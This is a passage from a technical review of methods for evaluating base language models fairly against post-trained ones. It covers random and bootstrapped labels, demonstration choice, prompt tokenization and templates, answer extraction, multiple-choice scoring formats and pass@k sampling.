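The sum is large when the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem both labelled "True". α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts from about eight examples with random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises U and occasionally one that lowers it.

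On two of three standard datasets, the labels found this way worked as well as gold labels. Wen and colleagues also report that ICM beat commercial chat models by a large margin. But they prompted the chat models zero-shot, while the base models got many examples or fine-tuning on the task. The chat models might also have done better with the same examples, so the result is weak evidence of how much ordinary post-training helps.

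Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, took ICM apart to find out which ingredients mattered. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and the 70-billion version for three other datasets. Every task was a true-or-false judgement that the model made immediately, without a chain of thought:

- GSM8K: is this proposed solution to an arithmetic problem correct?
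- TruthfulQA: is this answer to a question that invites a common misconception correct?
- Alpaca: is this response more helpful and harmless than the other one?
- Gender: is this blog post more likely than the other to be by a man?

Their simplest method was to put examples in the prompt with half labeled "True" and half "False" at random. A second method, bootstrapping, begins with the model's own zero-shot answers. Eight of those answers become the labels in a new prompt, which the model uses to answer more questions. Up to 128 of the new answers then go into a final prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues strengthened this method by correcting logical contradictions after each round. The table shows the share of the gap between the lowest and highest scores that each method recovered. For prompting, the lowest score is zero-shot and the highest uses many demonstrations with gold labels. For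 fine-tuning, the lowest is the model's score before fine-tuning and the highest is its score after fine-tuning on gold labels.

| Labels | In the prompt | As fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapped and made consistent | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The random-label prompts in this table had only two examples. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label scored within a point of gold-labelled examples. Scores on TruthfulQA rose about 13 points with four random examples.

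On GSM8K, four randomly labelled demonstrations raised accuracy by about 10 points to roughly 61%, and adding more did not raise it further. With gold labels, accuracy kept rising, to about 68% at 16 demonstrations. These figures imply a zero-shot score of around 51%, hardly better than chance. If a post-trained model scored 75% on the same judgements, it would lead the base model by 24 points when the base model was prompted zero-shot, 14 when it was given random labels and 7 when it was given gold labels.

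Most of the last 7 points, which gold labels added on GSM8K, probably came from elicitation rather than learning, as did the first 10. Bootstrapping recovered most of those 7 points with labels that the model had produced itself. The model received only the questions, an even split between true and false in its prompts, and the rule that contradictory answers can't both be true. A tester can therefore use a bootstrapped prompt to answer the objection that a few-shot baseline teaches the model, since the prompt contains no outside answers.

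The answer is weaker for TruthfulQA because its consistency rule, which Shrivastava and colleagues took from Wen's experiments, groups answers by whether they are actually correct. For a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, the dataset lists London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as answers with the same gold label. The rule forces the model to accept or reject all four together, so one obviously wrong answer reveals that the others are wrong too.

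On the Gender data, random labels brought the model well below its zero-shot score of about 75%, while gold-labelled demonstrations raised it to 78%. The 53–93% range therefore can't include this dataset. Perhaps the model recognised the task easily without examples, so the randomly labelled ones added little except false information. A single round of bootstrapping was enough to match the gold labels.

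Gold labels regained their advantage with more training data. Wen's experiments had used about 2,000 training examples, and Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 where the datasets were large enough. Fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about 10 points. The methods without gold labels mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50–55% within two passes over the data. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the larger runs probably teach the model something new. On these tasks, then, a few thousand labels mostly elicited what the model could already do, and training began to teach it new things at some point before 30,000.

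How ICM compares with the simpler methods remains uncertain. Shrivastava and colleagues ran Wen's published code with settings confirmed by the original researchers, but the accuracy of ICM's labels for Alpaca reached about 75% and then fell to 46%. They therefore had to use the ICM scores from Wen's paper, which a trailing space in the prompt may have lowered.

All of these datasets were also unusually convenient because they had balanced labels and definite answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested datasets without these features and found that no technique worked reliably. In one test, they prompted the model to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Wen and colleagues had already found a simpler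 version of this problem. When they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no way to infer that rule. Random or bootstrapped labels make a good baseline only when the examples suggest the intended task more strongly than any other. Otherwise the tester needs gold labels and has to accept that they may teach the model the task.

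### Similar examples and examples from the test

Many systems choose the demonstrations for each question by searching a labelled collection for the most similar items. Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026, *FEWMMBENCH*) compared this method with choosing examples at random, using 26 models that take both images and text, on nine kinds of task. For each of 250 questions per task, they retrieved the eight nearest examples by comparing image and text features. Nearly every model scored about the same with either method. Base models did gain from demonstrations in general, some by more than 10 points, while instruction-tuned models gained little or got slightly worse.

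Labels matter more when the demonstrations are similar to the test question. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) selected demonstrations for similarity and then randomised their labels, and performance dropped significantly on almost all datasets. The table at the start of the section shows why: someone who has just read that 7 × 8 = 56 is true can reject 54 without doing any arithmetic. A baseline with retrieved demonstrations therefore measures the model together with a searchable store of answers. The closer an example is to the question, the more its label is worth copying, and the less the score reflects what the model could do by itself.

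Retrieving the examples doesn't remove the advantage of instruction tuning, either. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit online promotion, gave base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen the same 32 retrieved demonstrations, and the tuned version did better in all three families. The paper attributes part of this to the tuned models following the required output format more closely. So even with 32 examples, part of the gap may still come from format.

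There is little direct evidence of how many points a base model gains from demonstrations taken from the test split, but the simplest error is easy to calculate. Suppose a tester takes four demonstrations from a 30-question test and still scores the model on those questions. A base model with a true accuracy of 40% that copies the four answers will score (4 + 0.4 × 26) / 30 = 48%. Dropping the four questions for both the base and post-trained models removes this error, though it also makes the scores noisier on a small test.

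Subtler leaks remain after that, because test questions often come in groups that share a passage, an image or a fact, and the answer to one can give away another, as with the four European cities. Dogan and colleagues kept their demonstrations separate from their test questions but took both from the same pools. This seems acceptable when the pool has no near-duplicates, and it makes the examples resemble the test questions, which Min and colleagues found raised scores by several points. Taking demonstrations from a separate split of the same dataset has the same advantage with less risk. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a large open model, was tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with five demonstrations from the validation split.

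### How many, and in what order

The number of demonstrations that helps depends on what the model has to get from them, which is why results on this question look contradictory. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight. They suggest that a few examples are enough to convey the format, the possible labels and the kind of text, and that only the mapping from text to label needs more. This fits Shrivastava's experiments on GSM8K, where demonstrations with random labels stopped helping after four, while those with gold labels kept helping up to 16. Dogan and colleagues found that eight examples were not consistently better than four and were sometimes worse.

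A base model may need many more examples when a task has many unfamiliar categories. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) used Banking77, in which a model sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B stayed near chance with one to five examples per class. It was still improving between 50 and 70 examples per class, though the instruction-tuned version remained far ahead with identical prompts. The usual 5-shot prompt can cover at most five of the 77 categories, so a near-zero baseline would mean very little. But a prompt with dozens of examples per class is effectively a small training set.

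Order matters because a model doesn't weigh all examples equally. Kossen and colleagues changed the relation between texts and labels partway through the prompt and found that the examples nearest to the question had the most influence. A prompt that ends with several "True" examples may therefore tilt the answers. A single demonstration has no others to balance its label. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of whether one sentence follows from another, the best single demonstration for most models was one labelled "entailment", with Mistral the exception. On one of the datasets, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 were better calibrated with no demonstration than with any single one. Shuffling the order for each question and balancing the labels takes little effort and helps a tester avoid mistaking a lucky arrangement for ability.

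### Worked reasoning and its length

On problems that take several steps, the demonstrations also show the model how much reasoning to write before it answers. Yandex varied the length of the reasoning in its demonstrations for MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The effect varied by model, but longer reasoning generally raised scores. This may be partly because a model imitates the length and so gets more tokens to compute with. If so, terse demonstrations limit a base model in a way that doesn't apply to a reasoning-tuned model.

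Even long demonstrations can cut a model's reasoning short on hard problems, so Yandex dropped them for its hardest tests and sampled many attempts at each problem. This works only for base models that reason at length without being shown how. GLM-4.5-Air, like the DeepSeek model described earlier, did much worse without demonstrations. Because a zero-shot prompt can help one base model and badly hurt another, a single rule for all of them is hard to defend.

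Even on easier problems, worked examples can help one model and hurt another. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing worked examples on five base models, using GSM8K and MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. The scores are pass@20, in percent.

| Base model | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, few-shot | MedCalc, zero-shot | MedCalc, few-shot |
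|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 83.3 | 42.7 | 52.1 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 93.3 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3B | 56.7 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 93.0 | 52.1 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 79.1 |

The paper concludes that few-shot prompting benefits base models too. Demonstrations raised scores by an average of 2.9 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MedCalc, but they lowered the score in five of the ten comparisons. Llama-3B gained 17 points on one test and lost 16 on the other. Testing all five models with demonstrations, or all five without them, would have put some baselines far too low.

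The content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. *InfiX-V1* varies the solution paths in its mathematics demonstrations and explains that identical ones cause a base model to repeat the template instead of working on the new problem. Every example still ends with the answer in the same form, so that the program can find it. The paper uses worked reasoning only for problems that need several steps of derivation, because it found that on questions of recall or reading, such reasoning encourages detours and makes the answer harder to extract.

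Dogan and colleagues found something similar with images, where worked reasoning in the demonstrations lowered the accuracy of every model they tested. That reasoning, written by the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, may just have suited the tasks badly. But such text also brings some of a post-trained model's habits into the base model's prompt, so testers who want a baseline untouched by post-training have another reason to be careful with it.

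### Choosing demonstrations for a baseline

On a short-answer test with familiar labels, four to 16 correct examples from a training or validation split, shuffled and balanced across labels, should bring out most of what a base model can do. If the tester also reports one score with random labels and another with bootstrapped labels, readers can see how much the result depends on correct answers in the prompt. For multi-step problems, the demonstrations should contain varied and fairly long reasoning. The tester should also try a zero-shot prompt, because whether it works better than demonstrations depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems. Examples retrieved for their similarity to the test question are best left out unless the post-trained model gets them too.

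Most of this advice rests on experiments with base models alone, often a single one, and on tasks with a few fixed labels. These experiments can show that a baseline was too low, but not how much of a particular post-trained model's lead would disappear with a better baseline. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared four base models, each given four demonstrations, with versions of the same models fine-tuned on instructions from 48 datasets. They tested both on 11 datasets from other tasks, using Rouge-L, which measures how much of the output overlaps with the reference answer, and averaged the scores over several wordings of each prompt.

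With the same number of demonstrations in the prompt, Qwen3-8B came much closer to its fine-tuned performance than the smallest Llama model did. Demonstrations raised the Llama model's score from 0.051 to 0.192, about a third of the gain from fine-tuning, which raised it to 0.479. They raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.434 to 0.660, compared with 0.634 for standard fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on several wordings of each task did slightly better than demonstrations, reaching up to 0.673.

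## Experiments on prompt format, answer extraction and scoring

A base model with good demonstrations can still lose marks for reasons unrelated to its ability. The prompt may end on the wrong character or contain chat markers that mean nothing to the model. The testing program may stop the output too early or too late, or fail to detect a correct answer. On multiple-choice tests, the score depends heavily on how the tester compares the options. Researchers have measured several of these effects separately, and some change a score by 20 points or more.

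### The last character of the prompt

A trailing space in the prompt may have lowered the ICM scores in Wen's paper, and an appendix to *InfiX-V1* explains how this can happen. In most tokenizers, the space before a word is part of that word's token, so after "Answer:" a model can continue with the single token " iron". If the prompt ends with a space, the space is a separate token, and the model has to continue with "iron" without it. This split is rare in training data, so the model gives the right word a low probability.

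Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the partial token problem and give an extreme example from Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model. The prompt ends with "natural language processin", and the model gives the only sensible continuation, "g", a probability of 0.002. In training, "processing" always appeared as one token, so "process" followed by a separate "in" is strong evidence that the next letter is not "g". The full phrase has a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ when split into tokens normally, about 30 million times higher than the 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ it has when the prompt ends before the "g".

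A single space at the end of an ordinary prompt can make a model fail to complete it correctly. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024), GPT-2 completes the proverb that begins "In the kingdom of the blind, the", but fails when a space is added after the last word.

Chat models mostly avoid this problem because, as *SuperBPE* (2025) points out, they typically have special tokens between the user's text and the answer, and no ordinary token can cross that boundary. A trailing space therefore tends to lower only the base model's score, which widens the gap. In early trials for *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, several base models often produced the end-of-text token instead of an answer when there was a space after the final colon, while the instruction-tuned models handled the space.

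*Mind the Gap* (2025) isolated the effect of how the space before the answer letter is tokenized. It used MMLU, where the tester compares the probabilities of the letters A to D after "Answer:". The tester can end the prompt with the space and look up "A", or leave the space out of the prompt and look up " A" as one token. Here are the zero-shot scores for the four models that the study tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

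| Model | Base, space in prompt | Base, space with letter | Tuned, space in prompt | Tuned, space with letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 67.28 | 68.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.16 | 76.64 | 82.31 | 82.60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 57.43 | 57.77 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 59.70 | 60.05 |

Keeping the space with the letter helped every model, and in three of the four pairs it helped the base version more. For Gemma, it turned the tuned version's 1.2-point lead into a tie. These effects are small, but on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a description continues, the same change raised Qwen 2.5 72B's score by over 11 points.

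The effect of moving the space before an answer from the prompt to the answer depends on the tokenizer. *InfiX-V1* illustrates the effect with the answer 42, but Llama 3.1's tokenizer always makes the space before a digit a separate token. When *Mind the Gap* numbered the options instead of lettering them, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% with the space in either place.

*InfiX-V1* therefore has a more precise rule than "no trailing space". A query must end with the same characters that come just before the answer in each demonstration. In the demonstrations for MATH, a set of competition problems, "Answer:" is followed by a space and "Let's think step by step", so the query ends at the colon. The prompts for DROP, a reading test, end with a line break because the reasoning in the demonstrations starts on a new line. The InfiX team checks each finished prompt with the tested model's tokenizer,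 then uses the same text for every checkpoint.

Checking whether a prompt ends partway through a token is more important outside English prose. English tokenizers split text before spaces, so a prompt that ends with a complete word is safe. Xu and colleagues found that 14 to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese fall inside a token. In code, more than half of punctuation marks end inside a token for six of the seven tokenizers they examined. In Python, for example, a closing bracket and the colon after it are often a single token, so a model gives the colon a low probability when the prompt stops at the bracket.

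Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and gave them the beginning of the copy. When that beginning ended partway through a token, accuracy fell by 60 to 95 points, and larger models did no better. Deleting the last token and letting the model write it again had mixed results. An exact method from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) restored accuracy to 100% by considering every token sequence that could cover the prompt.

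### Base models that do better without a template

Removing the chat template probably accounts for much of the improvement in the few-shot baseline of *PostTrainBench*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested templates directly. They gave base models 500 problems from the MATH training set in three forms:

- the bare question;
- the Qwen-Math template, which wraps the question in chat markers and asks for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a box;
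- the R1 template, which describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags, and opens the reasoning tag.

Liu and colleagues first measured only whether a model tried to answer, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the form of each response. Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek models tried to answer more often with the R1 template. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate without a template, and they call it nearly a pure base model. The three Qwen2.5 models tried to answer 100% of the time without a template.

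Liu and colleagues then scored two of the Qwen models on five mathematics tests, with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) and a limit of 3,000 tokens. The table gives the results on MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH) and the average over all five tests.

| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
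| Four demonstrations | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-Math template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Bare question | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

The 7B model scored about 14 points higher on average with the question alone than with the usual four-shot prompt, a relative improvement of 60%. A tester who followed the standard advice to give base models demonstrations would have greatly underestimated this baseline.

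Liu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen developers trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. A bare question would then match the training data more closely than a question in a template. The Qwen developers report that the pretraining data for their mathematics models included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model. Liu and colleagues' explanation fits the results, but they offer it as a hypothesis and had no version of Qwen trained without that data to compare.

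It also doesn't fully account for the zeros. A model that solves 69% of MATH-500 from bare questions can't have lost all its mathematical ability because the prompt included a few sentences about a conversation. Either it stopped giving answers or it gave them in a form that the marking program didn't recognise. Nobody can tell which from the scores alone, but someone could probably tell by reading 20 of the outputs.

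The choice of template also changes how much a training method seems to achieve. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with reinforcement learning under each of the three prompts. With a suitable set of training questions, all three versions reached an average of about 40%, so training added about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen-Math template and 7 with the bare question. In their account, the template destroys an ability the model already has, and training then rebuilds it. They advise more caution in claiming huge gains from reinforcement learning alone.

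No rule about templates seems to hold for all base models. The R1 template helped DeepSeek-V3-Base answer questions but reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B to zero. Newer base models may respond differently, since some, such as Yandex's, were pretrained with a chat template. Testing a bare question, a template and a few demonstrations on a small validation set takes little time and would have caught every failure in the table.

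### Stopping the output and finding the answer

A base model tends to write extra questions after its answer, so *InfiX-V1* ends generation at a stop string, which for MATH is "Question:". Without a stop string, a program that takes the last number in the output could score the model on a problem the model made up.

Stop strings can also remove good answers. For CRUXEval, a test of predicting what a program does, the prompt ends with the heading "### Reasoning", which is also a stop string. *InfiX-V1* specifies that stop strings apply only to newly generated text, since otherwise the heading in the prompt would trigger a stop before the model had written anything. But a model that began by repeating the heading would still be left with an empty answer and score zero.

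The token limit matters most for long solutions. If a model would solve a share *a* of the problems with unlimited space, and a share *t* of its correct solutions need more tokens than the limit allows, its score is about

a × (1 − t).

A model that could solve 80% of the problems scores 60% if a quarter of its correct solutions exceed the token limit. *InfiX-V1* sets the limit separately for each test: 512 tokens for MATH, 1,024 for DROP and MMLU-Pro, and 2,048 for CRUXEval. Every model gets the same limit on a given test, but the limit lowers scores more for models that write longer solutions.

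Some extraction rules penalise base models more than they appear to. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* allowed models 15 tokens to give a letter and counted a response as wrong if it contained more than one answer, for instance because the model had repeated the list of options. This rule is reasonable for judging whether a model follows instructions, but it also marks a base model wrong if it writes the right letter and then starts to copy the options.

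### Letters or full text

Log-likelihood scoring avoids most of these problems on multiple-choice tests, but testers can do it in two quite different ways. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating base models, illustrates both with a question about what the Earth's core mainly consists of. In the lettered format, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as options A to D, and the most probable letter is the model's answer. In the full-text format, often called cloze, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four words separately.

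The full-text format is closer to what a model does in pretraining, but it can't handle options such as "none of the above". The lettered format lets the model compare the options, but the model needs time to learn to match each letter to its text. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424, an open model, through its training. Its lettered score on MMLU stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens, while its full-text score was already informative. After that, the lettered score rose well above the full-text score.

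Small models may take much longer to learn this. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B scored 26.9% on lettered MMLU after training on 4 trillion tokens, where guessing would give 25%.

Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The weakest eight scored near chance with answer letters but above chance with full answer text. Llama 3 70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with full text. Published reports often don't make the format clear. Meta reported 78.6% for Llama 3 8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge", while a public leaderboard reported 60.2%, because Meta used letters and the leaderboard used full text.

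Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and keeping the better score for each model. This is a small version of the best-prompt comparison, and choosing the higher score introduces little error. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so even if a model's true accuracy was 50% in both formats and the errors were independent, the choice would add only about 0.8 points. *OPEN-1B* still followed the rule in September 2026, although it used letters alone for MMLU and some other tests to save computation. Using letters alone can make a weak base model's score almost meaningless. If a tuned version then scored 45%, it would be unclear how much of the gain came from knowledge and how much from learning to answer with a letter.

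The better format also depends on the test. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 22 models, using prompts without demonstrations. These are average scores on six of its eight tests.

| Test | Letters | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday concepts) | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank in a sentence) | 58.1 | 65.6 |
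| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |

Answer letters work better for questions such as "Which of the following...?", which hardly make sense without the options. Full answer text works better when the answer continues a passage. Adding up to ten demonstrations reduced the differences between the formats, but the worse format often still scored lower.

The HellaSwag result probably exaggerates how poorly letter answers work. Lee and colleagues gave the models an unfinished sentence, four lettered endings and the word "Completion:", but no indication that the task was to choose an ending. Gu and colleagues added "Choose the best continuation:" and five demonstrations, and their strongest models then did about as well with letters as with full text.

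Lee and colleagues then train a classifier that picks a format for each question, which raises scores considerably. But they list the index of the correct answer among its inputs, so the method isn't suitable for a baseline.

The order of the options can affect lettered scores but not full-text ones. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) therefore scores each lettered list twice, the second time in reverse order. Corrections for the length of the options seem to matter less. Gu and colleagues compared four of them, and the one they recommend for each test came within about a point of the best on average.

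Choices like these can largely reverse a ranking. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian base models in two defensible ways. One used the full text of the answers and measured accuracy, while the other used answer letters and measured the probability of the right answer. The two methods also adjusted and averaged the scores differently. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was −0.6, meaning that 12 of the 15 pairs of models were in the opposite order. The developers would have chosen different training data depending on which ranking they saw.

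### Why probability and prompting seem to disagree

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* tests models without showing them the question or the list of options. For about 89,000 multiple-choice questions, another model turned every option into a plain statement, such as "The Earth's core is primarily composed of iron". The tested model passed if it assigned the true statement a higher probability per token than the false ones. The study also tested the models on the original questions, using ordinary prompts with lettered options.

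Across 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, accuracy on the statements rose only slowly with size, and instruction tuning hardly changed it. Accuracy with prompts started lower but rose steeply and eventually overtook accuracy on the statements, at a smaller size for instruction-tuned models than for base models. Instruction tuning therefore seems to help a lot only when accuracy is measured with prompts.

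The study concludes that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its preferences into answers, without changing the preferences much. That would support the view of post-training as elicitation. But ranking statements could easily miss real gains in knowledge. The probability of a whole sentence depends partly on its style and on how common its words are, and for most models the best and second-best statements were almost equally probable. The rule against multiple answers may also have made base models' prompted scores too low.

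A control experiment in the appendix measured the probability that 51 of the models gave each option when the prompt contained the question and all the options. These scores rose with model size much as the prompted scores did, with no significant difference in slope (p = 0.58). This suggests that the main result depends on whether the model sees the question and its options, rather than on whether the tester reads probabilities or generated text. A tester can therefore use probabilities to avoid format problems with a base model and still let it compare the options. However, 51 models may be too few to detect a modest difference, and the correlation between the two kinds of score was only 0.54.

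### One model with scores of 62.0 and 80.7

In November 2026, two developers published mathematics scores for the base model DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. *InfiX-V1* reports 62.0% on MATH, and Yandex reports 80.7% on MATH-500. If a post-trained model scored 90% on both, the gain from post-training would be 28 points over the first baseline and 9 over the second.

| | *InfiX-V1* | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
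| Test set | MATH | MATH-500, a subset of MATH |
| Demonstrations | 4 | 5, Yandex's default |
| Reasoning in the demonstrations | Short (three sentences in the printed example) | Extended |
| How the team chose the settings | Tuned for each test, then the same for all models | Demonstrations that worked well for several models |
| Limit on the answer | 512 tokens | Presumably higher, to leave room for extended reasoning |
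| Marking | Rule-based extraction | A model as judge |
| Decoding | Greedy | Temperature 0, which is equivalent |

The prompt wording and the software probably differ too. Yandex's score may also be an average, since 80.7% of 500 problems is 403.5, and a single run with each answer marked right or wrong would give a whole number.

The test set alone is unlikely to explain the 18.7-point gap. If the 500 problems are a random sample of MATH, a model that solves 62% of the full set would score within about 4 points of that on the sample 95% of the time.

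Three other differences could each account for most of the gap. The token limit would be enough if 23% of the model's correct solutions ran past 512 tokens, since 80.7 × (1 − 0.23) is about 62. The extraction rule would be enough if it missed 23% of correct answers, for example by rejecting 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. The longer reasoning in Yandex's demonstrations could also be responsible.

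These causes also interact. A limit of 512 tokens may do little harm with short demonstrations, because the model probably writes short solutions, but it could cut off many solutions with extended demonstrations. So, as with prompting and training on LiveCodeBench, there is no single correct way to divide the 18.7 points between the demonstrations and the token limit.

The two reports rule out some explanations, because this model's scores are close on other tests they share. On MMLU-Pro, *InfiX-V1* reports 66.0% and Yandex reports 66.5%. On SuperGPQA, another exam, the scores are 43.0% and 46.1%. A damaged copy of the model or a general fault in either team's software would probably have affected these scores too. On TriviaQA, the model scored 86.6% in *InfiX-V1*, which required an exact match, and 89.4% in Yandex's report, which used a judge. Using a judge may therefore add a few points,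 though it could matter more for formulas, which can be written correctly in more ways than names can.

A tester could find the cause by running the model on all of MATH twice, once with each set of demonstrations and both times with a generous token limit. With greedy decoding, a lower limit or an extra stop string only cuts the same text short, so the tester could reproduce a 512-token limit by truncating copies of the outputs. Marking both versions by both methods, and scoring the 500 problems separately as well as the full set, would give 16 scores, one for every combination of demonstrations, limit, marking method and test set.

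### Changing one thing at a time

Unless Yandex's judge was far too lenient, the model can solve about 80% of MATH-500, so a result near 62% on those problems would be well below what it can do. But comparing the two reports doesn't show which setting another tester should change. *Mind the Gap* isolates one setting, the position of a space, by giving the same models the same questions and changing nothing else.

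Even a well-controlled experiment measures an effect only under its own conditions. For Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the space with the letter raised the score by 2.5 points with no demonstrations, 1.9 with five, and a statistically insignificant 0.5 when the model reasoned before answering. Some experiments also change more than they seem to. The templates that Liu and colleagues compared differ in their markers, their instructions and the form of answer they request, so the collapse under the R1 template can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

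Qian and colleagues compared many pairs of set-ups that differed in only one choice, varied everything else across the pairs, and counted how often each option won. Using several prompts and five demonstrations consistently helped. Full answer text worked better than answer letters for models with 2 billion parameters, but letters became more competitive in models with 7 billion or more. However, they judged set-ups by how steadily scores rose during training, how far scores were from chance and how stable the rankings were, so the set-ups that did best do not necessarily give a base model its highest score.

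## Studies that draw many samples or change how samples are drawn

A well-prompted base model may still solve a hard problem in only a few of its attempts, and a test that allows one attempt will usually miss those successes. Some researchers therefore draw many samples and count a problem as solved if any is correct. Others change the sampling so that good answers come up more often. Both approaches can raise a base model's score by tens of points, but most versions use much more computing time.

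### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is a noisy measure if the tester draws only k samples. Testers therefore usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only wrong answers. The tester averages the result over all problems.

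Suppose a base model gets 4 of 256 samples right on a problem, and a post-trained model gets 128 right. At k = 1, the base model scores 1.6% and the post-trained model 50%. At k = 64, the base model scores about 69% and the post-trained model almost 100%, and at k = 256 both score 100%. Raising k therefore shifts the measurement from how reliably a model solves a problem to whether it ever solves it.

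### The crossing curves

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers lets a model solve new problems. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the training used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Yue and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem for most tests and 1,024 for two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

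The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They found the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning, though the starting models in those tests already had some post-training.

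The researchers gave each base model the same zero-shot prompt as its trained counterpart and left out demonstrations because they might have affected its reasoning. Without demonstrations, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. This choice exaggerates the gain from training at k = 1. At large k, it probably strengthens the conclusion, since the base models overtook the trained models despite a poor prompt, although demonstrations could have made the base models' attempts less varied.

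How much the range narrows depends on how long training lasts. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
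| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the GRPO model and models trained with five other algorithms were still slightly ahead on MATH-500 at k = 256, each by at most 6 of the 500 problems. The clear decline came later in training. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the 2,000 training problems, and that much repetition may narrow a model more than training on a larger set would.

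### Lucky answers and long solutions

Pass@k means little on multiple-choice tests, because someone who guesses among four options has a 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, chance of being right at least once in eight tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would score only 3% at k = 32. At k = 1,024 it would score 64%, which is close enough to 77% (23 of 30 problems) to be a concern.

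Yue and colleagues controlled for lucky guesses by removing the AIME problems that the base model occasionally got right when it had to answer without reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much the same. Luck also can't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes a full set of unit tests.

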